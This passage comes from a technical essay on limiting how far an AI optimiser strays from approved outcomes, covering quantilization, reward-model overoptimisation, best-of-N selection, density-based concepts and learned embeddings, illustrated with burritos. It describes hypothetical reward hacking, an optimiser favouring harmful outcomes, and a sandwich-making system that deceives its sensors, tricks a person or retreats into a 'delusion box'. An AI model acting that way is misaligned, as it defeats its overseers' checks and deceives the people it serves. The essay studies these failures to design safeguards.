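One remedy is to treat the whole batch as a single outcome and choose from the top tenth of batches. This limits every kind of harm to ten times its natural level, including harm from combinations, but leaves little room for improvement. In a batch of 1,000, the average burrito would be only 0.06 standard deviations saltier than usual, compared with 1.75 if the AI quantilized each burrito separately. Taylor suggested limiting how unnatural the process that produces the AI's distribution can be. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. It assumes a form of independence between costs, which can miss harms such as a message spelled out across many burritos.

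Butterfly effects are a problem even for a single burrito, since making one could conceivably change history for better or worse. Suppose half of all burritos eventually cause 2,000 units of good and the other half cause 2,000 units of harm. Ordinary cooks can't tell which is which, so the expected good and harm are both 1,000 and cancel out. An AI that could tell might make only the harmful half. This takes one bit of unnaturalness and stays within Taylor's bound, since the expected harm has only doubled, but the expected good has fallen to zero. A commenter on her post made the general point that a bound on loss doesn't limit how much worse than random the AI's results can be once benefits count too.

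### Density ratios and learned scores

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they select answers with a reward model, which is trained to estimate how highly people would rate each answer. The estimate is usually reasonable for a base model's typical answers, but strong selection finds answers whose scores are too high. The base model's distribution corresponds to P. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that safe optimisation requires strict limits on how far a model moves from the distribution where its objective is reliable.

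Training commonly includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) over the AI's own choices. Taylor's measure uses the maximum instead. Suppose an AI samples ordinary burritos 99% of the time and makes one with a salt score of at least 10.9 the other 1%. Its KL divergence is only about 0.8 bits, while its unnaturalness is about 84 bits, so the average can be low even when there is a serious risk. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares such constraints more broadly and says their guarantees "depend on the quantity actually controlled".

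Recent theory often uses a quantity between the two, which is the average of the ratio itself, without the logarithm. Call it C. In the salty example, C is about 10^23, so a limit on C would expose the problem. It also gives a bound on errors in a score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_Q[error] ≤ √(C · E_P[error²]).

If the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers is 0.01 and C is 100, its average error on the selected answers is at most 0.1.

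Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used this kind of argument to study keeping the best of N answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, they showed that the chosen answer falls short of a good alternative by at most

C/N + √(N · E_P[error²]),

where C now measures how far the good alternative is from the base model. The first term shrinks as the AI draws more answers, because a good one is more likely to be among them. The second grows, because an answer with a badly inflated score is more likely to be there too. With C = 10 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the bound is about 0.2 for 100 answers. For 10,000 it is about 1, the whole range of rewards. Huang and colleagues proved that the damage from large N is real in some cases. In their experiment with school maths problems, accuracy first rose with N and then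 fell.

They proposed a method that keeps the amount of computation separate from the amount of optimisation. It gives each answer the probability

Q(y) = P(y) · max(0, r(y) − t)/s,

where r(y) is the estimated reward, s sets how cautious the method is, and t is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer raises the probability of every outcome above its cutoff by the same factor, whereas here the factor grows with the score. It never exceeds roughly 1/s, however many answers the AI draws. In the example, the best choice of s is about 0.003, which allows a ratio of about 300, or 8 bits. The shortfall is then about 0.03, and no method can do much better in the worst case.

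*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) also supports limiting the ratio rather than the number of draws. It analyses normally distributed reward errors. When the AI keeps the best of N answers, the average error of its choice grows without limit as N increases, but the average error levels off when the choice is randomised.

For an agent that takes many steps, limiting each action may not be enough, because small changes can lead it into unfamiliar situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares how often two policies visit each combination of situation and action. In its traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving, but the correlation breaks down when an AI maximises speed. The paper proves that penalising a form of C computed from visit frequencies can guarantee an improvement in the true goal, and that a stronger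 correlation allows a weaker penalty. This penalty gave better results than limits on individual actions in simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood glucose, and in language-model training.

### How large a ratio to allow

All these methods need someone to decide how much optimisation is acceptable. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the amount from data. They start with a safe policy P, an optimised policy Q and a user's limit on the rate of violations. The AI acts in proportion to

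min(Q(x), b · P(x)),

so an action that the optimised policy strongly favours gets at most b times its safe probability before rescaling. Rescaling matters. Suppose the safe policy takes an unusual action 1% of the time and the optimised policy takes it 90% of the time. With b = 10, the combined policy takes it half of the time, which is 50 times the safe rate.

They choose b by starting with a very small value and increasing it. At each step, they estimate the violation rate from records of the safe policy, weighting each record by its final density ratio and assuming the worst case for the next action. They stop before the estimate passes the user's limit. Their theorem guarantees that the violation rate stays within the limit on average, apart from an error that depends on how much b would change if one record were different.

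Suppose this rule is applied with a limit of 1% to 1,000 records. If none of them contains a violation, only the worst-case allowance for the next action contributes to the estimate. The records' weights add up to about 1,000, so if the largest possible ratio is M, the estimate is M/(1,000 + M). This stays within 1% as long as M is at most about 10, so the 1,000 records justify a little over 3 bits of optimisation. If the limit is one violation in a million, the same 10-fold ratio requires about 10 million records with no violations.

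In one of the experiments, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints. Limiting the violation rate to somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. That is encouraging for laboratory design, where a failed attempt does little harm, but a limit that high would be useless for food. The guarantee also holds only on average over situations, and it assumes that people can recognise violations in the records, so a slow poison that nobody detected would count as a success.

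P itself may be wrong, for example if someone has tampered with the model that represents it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) reduces this risk by combining several models without knowing which ones are safe. Suppose there are three models and at least two are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. The chance of accepting the output is the average of the two lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all three. If one model assigns an output a probability of 0.3 and the others assign it 0.001, the chance of acceptance is about 1%. After R rejections, the algorithm stops without producing an output.

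The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models. As with Taylor's bound, this holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to specify one, but the risk can add up over repeated use. Safe models may also rarely agree, in which case the algorithm often produces nothing. If each round has a 10% chance of acceptance, this happens about 35% of the time with R = 10. Raising R to 50 cuts this to about 0.5% but makes the bound on risk five times as high.

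## How the description of outcomes decides what counts as small

Suppose people have approved screwdrivers of a single design, with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 2 decimetres, and an AI looks for the smallest region that holds half of them. It could measure the region's size in terms of length, volume (proportional to length cubed), or the number of screwdrivers that fit end to end on a shelf (inversely proportional to length).

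| Size measured by | Lengths 1 to 1.5 | Lengths 1.5 to 2 | Smallest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 | 0.5 | any half |
| Length cubed | 2.375 | 4.625 | 1 to 1.5 |
| One divided by length | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1.5 to 2 |

Anyone who knows one of these numbers can calculate the other two, so all three describe the screwdrivers equally well. But the AI would make only the shorter half if the screwdrivers were described by volume, and only the longer half if they were described by inverse length. The two halves meet only at length 1.5.

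The change-of-variables formula explains the difference. Suppose a recoding f turns each outcome x into y = f(x). A tiny interval around x keeps its probability, but its length changes by a factor of |f′(x)|. The new density is therefore

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Here p(x) is 1 for every length from 1 to 2. For length cubed, the new density is 1/(3x²), which falls from 0.33 at length 1 to 0.08 at length 2. For inverse length, the density is x², which rises from 1 to 4. With several features, the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which f multiplies tiny volumes, replaces f′.

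A higher quota limits how much the two regions can differ. With α = 0.9, they run from 1 to 1.9 and from 1.1 to 2, so they share 80% of approvals. In general, two regions that each leave out at most a tenth of approvals must share at least 80% of them under any recoding. They can still exclude entirely different unusual outcomes.

Recodings used in practice can change which outcomes have the lowest density. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) looked for unusual events in simulated particle collisions, described by the masses of two jets of particles. Physicists often replace such masses by their logarithms, which multiplies the density by the product of the masses. They estimated the density both ways and listed the 1% of events with the lowest density under each. The two lists shared only about 20% of their events. Errors in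 the estimates may explain part of the difference, but multiplying the density by the product of the masses is enough on its own to reorder events.

### Recodings that rearrange the densities

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proposed that any method for sorting outcomes into usual and unusual should, given unlimited data and computing power, classify them the same way under any continuous, invertible recoding. The classification is about the outcome itself, and the numbers are only one way of describing it. Similarly, a classifier that recognises cats perfectly in one image format can do so in any other by first converting the image back.

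Density level sets violate this principle. One of Le Lan and Dinh's examples replaces ordinary coordinates with a distance from the centre and a set of angles. We can make the same change for the previous section's burritos, which had 100 independent, normally distributed features. In the original coordinates, the smallest region was a ball, and an optimiser could pick an absurdly salty burrito inside it. In the new coordinates, the density is multiplied by r⁹⁹, where r is the distance from the centre, and by some factors that depend on the angles. The density is now zero at the centre, so the smallest region has a hole there.

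Whether a minimum volume set contains the salty burrito depends on the order of the features. If salt comes first, a burrito that is average in everything else lies at a pole of the coordinate system, where the density is zero, so the minimum volume set excludes it. If salt comes last, the same burrito lies on the equator, where the density is highest. With salt at 9.95 standard deviations, it is one of the densest points of all, so every minimum volume set contains it.

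Another recoding, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, removes all differences in density. It replaces a burrito's weight with its percentile, the share of approved burritos that weigh less. It then replaces salt content with its percentile among approved burritos of the same weight, and continues in this way through the other features. This spreads the approved outcomes evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. The method requires a density that is positive throughout a convex space. A region's volume in the cube equals its probability, so all regions that hold exactly nine tenths of approvals are tied for smallest. The typical set can't single out a region either, because all outcomes have the same surprise.

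Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 goes further and shows that a recoding can produce almost any densities. Let s(x) be the desired density at outcome x, where s must be continuous and stay above some positive number. The recoding changes only the last feature, stretching it by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point. By the change-of-variables formula, the new density is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). For example, to swap densities of 0.4 and 0.1, the recoding stretches the space fourfold around the first outcome and compresses it fourfold around the second.

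With a quota of 0.9, someone could draw a ball around the best tenth of approved burritos and choose a description of outcomes that makes the density 0.1 inside the ball and 1 everywhere else, with a smooth transition between them. The smallest region that meets the quota would then be essentially everything outside the ball, including four-kilogram burritos that people hardly ever approve.

One might try to prevent this by fixing the distribution in advance, for instance by requiring the recoded outcomes to follow a standard normal distribution. Proposition 2 shows that this isn't enough if there are at least two features. For any two outcomes inside the space, some continuous, invertible recoding swaps their densities but leaves the distribution as a whole exactly as it was. The proof has four steps:

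1. Recode the outcomes so that they fill a cube evenly.
2. Stretch the cube until a ball centred midway between the two outcomes fits inside it and contains both.
3. Rotate the ball's interior in thin shells. The shell through the two outcomes makes half a turn, which swaps them, and the turn shrinks to nothing at the ball's surface. Rotation preserves volume, so the outcomes remain evenly spread.
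4. Undo the stretching and the first recoding.

Such a recoding could swap a typical 450-gram burrito with a rare two-kilogram one without changing how a graph of all the approved burritos looks. Because the recoding is continuous, it would also swap their close neighbours. An AI that used the new coordinates could therefore accept some two-kilogram burritos and reject some typical ones, even if it knew the density perfectly.

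In another example, each colour is described by three numbers between 0 and 256. Almost all the pixels in a small image are shades of black, spread over a cube with sides of length 10. About one in a thousand is white, and the white pixels lie in a cube with sides of length 1. One in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, in another cube of that size. A person looking at the image would see about 16 white specks on black and call them the outliers. But the white cube has a thousandth of the black cube's volume and about a thousandth of its probability, so both have a density of roughly 0.001. The grey cube has a density of 0.0001, so a density threshold can single out the one or two grey pixels, which a person would barely notice.

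The white specks are rare but closely packed, like the faulty burritos that an inspector kept approving in an earlier example. To a person, white is very different from black, but volume in these three numbers does not reflect that difference.

### Carrying the measure along

These results depend on recoding the outcomes and then measuring ordinary volume in the new coordinates, which implicitly changes the reference measure μ. They therefore do not make the definition of a minimum volume set inconsistent.

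Suppose instead that μ moves with the outcomes, so that the recoded version of a region G has the size that G had before:

P_new(f(G)) = P(G) and μ_new(f(G)) = μ(G).

Every region then keeps both its probability and its size, so the smallest region that meets the quota is the same set of outcomes in new coordinates. The density of P relative to μ doesn't change either. If p and m are the densities of P and μ in the old coordinates, the recoding divides both by |f′(x)|, which cancels in the ratio p(x)/m(x).

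Suppose someone decides that the size of a set of screwdrivers means the volume of material. In terms of length x, μ has density 3x², so the ratio of P's density to μ's is 1/(3x²). The smallest region that holds half of the approvals runs from 1 to 1.5. In terms of inverse length, u = 1/x, P has density 1/u² and μ has density 3/u⁴. The ratio is u²/3, which again equals 1/(3x²), so the region is the same.

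Evans and Shakhatreh (2008), in *Optimal properties of some Bayesian inferences*, proved that the two kinds of choice are equivalent. They studied regions for an unknown quantity, such as the success rate of a treatment, but the same mathematics applies to outcomes. Recoding the quantity and keeping the rule for size gives the same region as keeping the quantity and changing the rule. So the coordinates matter only through μ, which Scott and Nowak's theorems take as given.

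Evans and Shakhatreh also show that, for a single feature whose density p is positive everywhere and has finite variance, every interval with the right probability is the smallest region for some μ. For an interval with midpoint c, one such μ has a density proportional to p(x) · (1 + (x − c)²). The ratio of P's density to μ's is then highest at c and falls off equally on both sides.

If the weights of approved burritos follow N(0,1), the interval from −1.28 to 4 holds 90% of approvals, and some measure μ makes it the smallest region that does. It includes weights near 4 but excludes weights just below −1.28, where approvals are over a thousand times as dense by the ordinary measure. Both this interval and the usual region are minimum volume sets, each under its own μ, so choosing between them requires a reason to prefer one μ.

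### Choosing the reference measure

*Background outcomes.* If μ is itself a probability distribution, the smallest region is the one least likely to contain an outcome drawn from μ. This suggests using a background distribution, such as the dishes ordinary kitchens make. A region is then narrow if ordinary dishes seldom fall inside it. An outcome belongs in the region if it is much more common among approved burritos than among dishes in general. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to tell a mixed set of events from a background set, and it did equally well in all the coordinate systems they tried.

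For estimating an unknown quantity, Evans and Shakhatreh recommend the prior distribution, which represents what people believed before they saw the data. They think it is clearly inappropriate to focus on false values far outside the range that is realistic under the prior. This advice is reasonable for an estimate but wrong for an AI's goal, because an optimiser may look for exactly those outcomes that people would give no probability based on ordinary experience.

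For example, suppose approved burritos make up a twentieth of all dishes, and so are 20 times as common among approvals as in the background. Suppose the background gives burritos full of tiny machines a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, while the AI's imperfect model of the approved burritos gives them 10⁻¹². Their ratio is 1,000, so they enter the region before any ordinary burrito does. Preventing this requires μ to give some weight to every outcome the AI could reach. Mixing the background with a uniform distribution, as Steinwart and colleagues' framework allows, provides that weight, but someone has to choose the coordinates in which the distribution is uniform.

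*Code length.* Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, took μ from a file compressor. If the compressor shortens a description of x to L(x) bits, they treat 2^(−L(x)) as its background probability. Their score for how unusual x looks is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where p is the learned model of the approved examples. The score is positive if the compressor describes x in fewer bits than the model needs. A region is narrow by this measure if it contains few outcomes with short codes.

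The table gives made-up figures for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Bits under the model | Bits under the compressor | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burrito | 5,000 | 5,600 | −600 |
| Uniform frozen block | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Burrito full of tiny machines | 9,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

The model assigns the frozen block by far the highest probability of the three because the block is so simple. The block is even simpler by the compressor's measure than by the model's, so the score rejects it. This rules out the small, cold, crystalline burritos that a preference for high probability would favour.

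The researchers tested the score on a network that had learned the density of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Density alone ranked a photograph of a house number as more unusual than one of the training kind in only 8% of comparisons, while the score did so in 95%. But with another network, the score did little better than chance at picking out photographs of other everyday objects, which are about as complex as the training images. A general compressor responds to complexity, so it may not distinguish a poisoned burrito from an equally complex safe one.

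The file format also matters. An image compressor can hardly shorten an encrypted photograph, even though the file contains the same picture. To keep the same measure μ for encrypted files, one has to decrypt each file before compressing it.

*The universal prior.* The limiting case of a compressor is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The universal prior gives x a weight of about 2^(−K(x)), so a region is narrow if it contains few outcomes that a short program can produce. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, measure how unusual an outcome is by its randomness deficiency,

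δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P),

where K(x | P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can consult a description of P. A typical outcome needs about −log₂ P(x) bits. If a much shorter program exists, x has some pattern that chance would rarely produce.

The average of 2^δ(x) over approved outcomes is the sum of 2^(−K(x | P)), which is at most 1. So the chance that an approved outcome has a deficiency δ(x) of k bits or more is at most 2^(−k), and outcomes with a deficiency below about 3.3 bits account for at least 90% of approvals. Up to a constant, the deficiency also detects every anomaly that any computable score of the same kind could detect.

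Deficiency, which is an outcome's surprise minus the length of its shortest description, would detect the strange burritos that searches found inside the ball. Suppose we record each of the 100 burrito features to the nearest hundredth of a standard deviation. An ordinary burrito then has a surprise of about 869 bits, and the extremely salty one has only slightly more, at 882. But "salt 10.9, everything else average" describes the salty burrito completely. If that description takes 80 bits, the burrito's deficiency is about 800 bits. The burrito with ordinary-looking values that are positive in the first 50 features and negative in the rest would have a deficiency of roughly 100 bits, because its description can state the pattern of signs instead of listing each one.

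A short search program that always returns the same best point is a short description of that point, so the point can have a high deficiency. If an AI instead chooses at random within Taylor's limit of k bits of unnaturalness, the average of 2^δ over its outcomes is at most 2^k, so a deficiency δ far above k is rare.

The universal prior also rules out some harmless outcomes. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the centre of a normal distribution counts as an outlier, because it is a special value that a random draw would almost never hit exactly. A perfectly average burrito would be ruled out, and so would a product that a factory makes identical every time.

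No program can compute K in general, and changing the programming language can shift its value by up to a constant. In practice, one has to estimate K with a compressor, which can only overestimate it. This makes the estimated deficiency too low, which is the dangerous direction of error because an AI that relied on the estimate would accept outcomes whose pattern the compressor had missed.

*Learning a concept using only positive examples* considers a different role for the universal prior, in which the training burritos are random draws from that prior, restricted to a simple set of good burritos. This assumption removes the bias towards simple, orderly burritos that comes with uniform draws, but Taylor still thought it too strong to give reasonable results.

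*A default policy.* One could also let μ be the distribution of outcomes that would follow if the AI used a default policy, such as doing nothing. A region is then narrow if the world would seldom end up there without the AI's help. But outcomes that only the AI could bring about have zero size by this measure, so a region could include them without getting any larger. Taylor's post uses its natural distribution in the opposite way, to make rare outcomes harder to choose.

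A commenter on the post suggested comparing how probable future events are if the AI makes a particular burrito and if it does not. A large difference means that the burrito is dangerous or that the AI can predict butterfly effects. If only a few possible burritos make a large difference, those are probably the ones to avoid. Unlike a measure of size, this comparison tests how much an outcome changes the world.

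A default of random action makes more sense as a measure of size. If μ came from feeding random instructions to the machine that prints burritos, a region's size would be the chance that those instructions produce an outcome in it. Most of the output would presumably be inedible, so μ would put most of its weight on things nobody wants. Sizes would also depend on the machine's instruction language, since an outcome that many instruction files produce would count as large.

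### Bad coordinates or bad estimates

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think the problem in practice is estimation error rather than recoding when a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives house numbers a higher density than its training images. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true distribution of such photographs, even with infinitely many draws. Recoding only multiplies densities by positive factors, so if a house number's true density is zero, it stays zero in every coordinate system and cannot rank above that of a genuine training image.

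A very small error can make an unacceptable outcome as likely as an acceptable one. Suppose a million acceptable outcomes are equally likely and there are 100 unacceptable ones. If a model moves a ten-thousandth of the probability to the unacceptable outcomes, spread evenly, each becomes about as likely as an acceptable one. The model's average surprise on acceptable outcomes, in natural logarithms, rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156. A test on new approved examples would hardly detect the change, and the model would generate an unacceptable outcome only about once in 10,000 samples.

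Le Lan and Dinh reply that the assumption of zero density is doubtful. Even slight Gaussian noise in a set of photographs gives every possible image positive density, and the networks people use also spread probability over the whole space. They caution against trusting the intuition that two sets of images have no overlap, because intuition about density in many dimensions has been wrong before. Nobody knows in general whether all the anomalies that matter lie where the true density is zero.

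An identity that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work helps to locate the disagreement. Let M be the learned model and B the distribution of unwanted outcomes. The average log-density of approved outcomes exceeds that of unwanted ones by

KL(B‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(B) − H(P),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is entropy. Recoding leaves both divergences unchanged, because they depend on ratios of densities. The entropies do change, so all the influence of the coordinates is in the last two terms. If the model is perfect and B lies entirely where P is zero, KL(B‖M) is infinite and the coordinates cannot matter, as Zhang and colleagues maintain. If the model gives unwanted outcomes even a little probability, that term may be finite. A low entropy for B can then reverse the order, even with a model that fits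 the approved outcomes well.

Both arguments apply to a goal learned from examples. With perfect approvals and exact knowledge of P, the choice of μ affects only which acceptable outcomes the region leaves out. But an AI that learns from a finite sample must assign some probability to outcomes it has not seen. Whether a small probability is enough to put an outcome in the region depends on how much weight μ gives that outcome.

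Both sides agree that someone has to say what the unwanted outcomes might look like. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for any test based on a single score, there are unwanted distributions that it detects no better than chance. Suppose weight and salt vary independently and have standard normal distributions. If we move every burrito to a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre, each keeps the same density, so a density threshold cannot tell the moved burritos from the originals. A μ with extra measure along the diagonal could exclude many of them, but only someone who suspected that unwanted outcomes lie there would choose it.

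### Causes and observations

All of these recodings are invertible, but a photograph loses information because many different burritos can produce the same image. Accepting a region of photographs therefore means accepting every burrito whose photograph falls inside it. Raising the density threshold or changing the measure on photographs cannot separate a safe burrito from a poisoned one that looks the same.

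Yudkowsky therefore requires a conservative concept to cover the causes of the AI's observations. Without this requirement, an AI that is supposed to produce smiles could succeed by putting a picture of a smiling face in front of its camera.

To apply the model to causes, the AI needs a distribution P over burritos rather than photographs. It could work out how probable each possible cause of each approved photograph is, then average over the photographs. Suppose that, under its world model, one kitchen burrito in a billion contains ricin. If the photographs give no evidence about ricin, P also assigns poisoned burritos a probability of one in a billion. A μ with enough weight on poisoned burritos then keeps them out of the minimum volume set. This protection comes from what the AI knows about kitchens. If its world model has no variable for toxins, a safe burrito and a poisoned one are the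 same point, just as they were in the photographs.

Describing causes also removes some arbitrary effects of measurement. Le Lan and Dinh mention that manufacturers tuned colour film and image sensors to a standard reference picture, the "Shirley card". Distances between the colours in a photograph therefore partly reflect the manufacturers' decisions rather than the object photographed.

But we still have to choose μ. Suppose an AI's model has hidden variables z that stand for the causes of its images. If we replace z by f(z) and adjust the rest of the model to undo f, it predicts the same images, so no number of images can determine the right coordinates for the causes. By Proposition 2, requiring z to follow a standard normal distribution would not help. Features learned by networks have the same problem.

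*Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) calls it a defect that highest-density regions change when the unknown quantity is recoded. *Tree based credible set estimation* (2020) describes a remedy by Rousseau and Robert, which replaces ordinary volume with Jeffreys measure. This measure does not depend on the coordinates, and it counts a range of values as large if the data make it easy to distinguish the values in it.

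For burritos, this measure would define size by what the sensors can distinguish. If they can't detect a toxin below a certain dose, the set of all burritos with less than that dose has size zero, so a region can include them without getting larger. The measure gives the same answer in all coordinates, but it brings back the problem that led Yudkowsky to ask for causes.

A burrito's causes also form a sequence, since someone chooses ingredients and then cooks them. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the randomness deficiency of the ingredients and the finished burrito together equals, up to a constant, the deficiency of the ingredients plus the deficiency of the burrito given those ingredients. So if a burrito is strange, one can tell whether the ingredients or the cooking went wrong. Ebtekar and colleagues also describe a related result for simpler scores. If nature supplies ingredients that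 score at least 5 bits, the chance that the burrito scores 15 bits or more is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

These results assume that the ingredients carry no information about how the cooking works. Someone who understands the cooking can break that assumption by picking ingredients that each look ordinary but have an extreme effect together. An optimiser may do this, so its burrito can be far outside the approved range even if every ingredient passes inspection and the oven works normally.

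## Why a learned embedding can loosen the concept

An embedding is a learned function φ that turns a long description of an outcome, such as a photograph or a chemical analysis, into a shorter list of numbers called features. A tight region is usually easier to learn in feature space than among the original descriptions, because a region in fewer dimensions usually takes far fewer examples to learn. Distances in feature space can also better reflect how much two outcomes differ. For example, shifting a photograph of a burrito one pixel to the right changes most of its numbers, but a good network gives both versions nearly the same features.

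Taylor and colleagues suggested this approach in their 2016 agenda. A system would find the important features of its training examples, then make new objects that resemble the examples in those features only. They doubted this would get rid of strange cases. If the features came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild each example, the autoencoder might wrongly match some weird objects to the training data.

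### What the region accepts

Suppose an AI has learned a region R in feature space. The outcomes it accepts are the preimage of R,

φ⁻¹(R) = {x : φ(x) ∈ R},

which means every outcome x whose features land in R. The preimage has the same probability as R, because an approved outcome lies in one exactly when its features lie in the other. If R holds nine tenths of approvals, so does the preimage, and a conformal guarantee about that share still applies.

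The size of R, however, is a poor guide to the size of its preimage. If an embedding reduces the 196,608 numbers in a 256-by-256 colour photograph to 100 numbers, each with the same 256 possible values, then each list of features corresponds on average to 256^196,508 different pictures, a number with about 473,000 digits. Nearly all of these pictures are meaningless noise, but an optimiser needs only one that scores well. Even a single point in feature space could therefore be a very loose concept.

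One could instead measure R by the volume of its preimage, for example by embedding random outcomes and counting how many land in R. This would show that a region is loose but might not help to tighten the region. If φ maps a burrito to the same point with or without ricin, any R that excludes the burrito with ricin also excludes the one without it.

### Three directions, two of them kept

Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, keeps the directions in which examples vary most and drops the rest. Suppose three independent, normally distributed numbers describe each approved burrito. The grams of rice have a variance of 100 and the grams of cheese a variance of 25. The third number is a toxin meter's reading in milligrams. No approved burrito contains the toxin, so the readings vary only because of noise in the meter, with a variance of 0.01.

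With all three numbers, the smallest region that holds 90% of approvals is an ellipsoid. It extends 2.5 standard deviations in each direction, so rice may differ from its average by up to 25 grams, cheese by up to 12.5 grams, and the toxin reading by up to 0.25 milligrams. A burrito with 50 milligrams of toxin is far outside this region, 500 standard deviations from the average.

If we now keep only the two directions of largest variance, we retain 99.992% of the total variance, so by the usual standard almost nothing is missing. The smallest region is now an ellipse that allows 21.5 grams of variation in rice and 10.7 in cheese. The limits on these two harmless ingredients are slightly tighter than before, but there is no limit on the toxin. A burrito with average rice, average cheese and 50 milligrams of toxin lies at the ellipse's exact centre.

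A conservative concept excludes poisons because the approved examples never contain them, so the examples hardly vary in toxin level. Compression by variance drops the directions with the least variance first, so it systematically discards the measurements needed to exclude poisons. With a perfect meter, the toxin readings would have no variance at all, and dropping them would appear to lose no information.

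Units matter here too. If the toxin readings were in micrograms, their variance would be 10,000, and the compression would keep them and drop the cheese measurements.

Photographs of factory products show the same effect. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, described good products by 272 features from a network trained on everyday images, then fitted a normal distribution to those features. The detector scored 96.7 out of 100 at telling defective products from good ones. Dropping the components that held the last 1% of the variance reduced the score to 93.4, and dropping the last 5% reduced it to 87.1. When they kept only the components with the last 1%, the detector still scored 96.1.

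Testing the features on their original task may not reveal the loss. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) studied a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The first 9 of 512 components were enough to classify 94.1% of images correctly, the same as all 512. But unusual images also stood out in the low-variance components, which the classifier didn't need.

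### The sandwich, the fake and the delusion box

Taylor and colleagues also used an embedding to define a goal directly. They imagined a system that has to make sure there is a sandwich in a room. It has a learned model of the world, in which a very long list of variables describes each state S. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the state that the system then infers becomes the example, G. The utility of any other state is

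U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖,

so a state scores higher the closer its features are to those of G. The states that score above a given level are the preimage of a ball around φ(G).

In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, placed a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricked a person into pressing the button that reports food. The two states produce the same observations at first, so φ needs another way to separate them. Taylor and colleagues proposed choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(S) predicts what the system would observe after any future action. Moving the camera would show that the picture is flat, so A and B lead to different predictions and should have different features.

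This may not work for state C, in which the system has unplugged its camera and scale and connected itself to a "delusion box", a virtual reality it has programmed. The box can imitate everything that would follow from A, so features chosen for prediction may be identical in A and C. Taylor and colleagues admitted that a sandwich is probably easier to make than a virtual world, but thought a system might use the box instead if its real task were very hard.

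They suggested requiring "slow" features, which cannot change much from one moment to the next. Just before the system enters the box, it can still back out and see that the table is empty. That earlier state leads to different predictions than A does, so its features should be some distance D from φ(A). If features can move by at most s in one step, φ(C) is still at least D − s from φ(A).

They said the idea needed more work. One difficulty is that the bound weakens with time, so after D/s steps in the box, the features could have drifted to φ(A) without exceeding the speed limit. Lowering the speed limit s would delay this, but also delay the features' response to a real sandwich.

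The dangers φ encodes depend on what it has to predict. A slow poison in a sandwich doesn't change the readings from a camera and a scale, but it would change the data if the system also observed the health of whoever ate the sandwich.

### A volume penalty in latent space

Turner's loss function penalizes the volume that a classifier accepts, but he could not count that volume directly for photographs. He thought it most promising to measure the volume in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, which represents each example as a small cloud of points in a space with fewer dimensions. He would search inwards from the outside of this space to map the surface of each accepted class. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so he expected locating the surface to be enough.

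The number of measurements grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions, which is a reason to use few dimensions. But Turner also noted that the latent space needs enough dimensions to keep unknown inputs from being mapped among the known classes. Training an autoencoder only on the known classes does little to make it learn the dimensions that separate them from unknown inputs.

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the case where both halves of the autoencoder are linear. At its best setting, the model recovers the principal components of its training data. It treats whatever it cannot reconstruct as noise with variance σ², and it leaves out any direction that varies less than that. With σ² fixed at 1, the model learns about rice and cheese but not the toxin, even with a spare third latent variable.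 It also leaves out the toxin if it has only two latent variables and learns σ², which then settles at 0.01. Lucas and colleagues found that the linear analysis also predicted much of what happens in large nonlinear models.

A volume penalty in such a latent space would narrow the accepted amounts of rice and cheese, but would charge nothing for toxin.

### Limiting the reconstruction error

An autoencoder that ignores the toxin cannot reconstruct it. In the example, compressing a burrito to rice and cheese and then expanding it again gives a toxin reading of about zero, so the reconstruction error is the burrito's original toxin reading. An AI could therefore require a small reconstruction error as well as features inside R. The table shows the limits when the two conditions together must accept 90% of approvals.

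| Rule | Rice (grams) | Cheese (grams) | Toxin reading (milligrams) |
|---|---|---|---|
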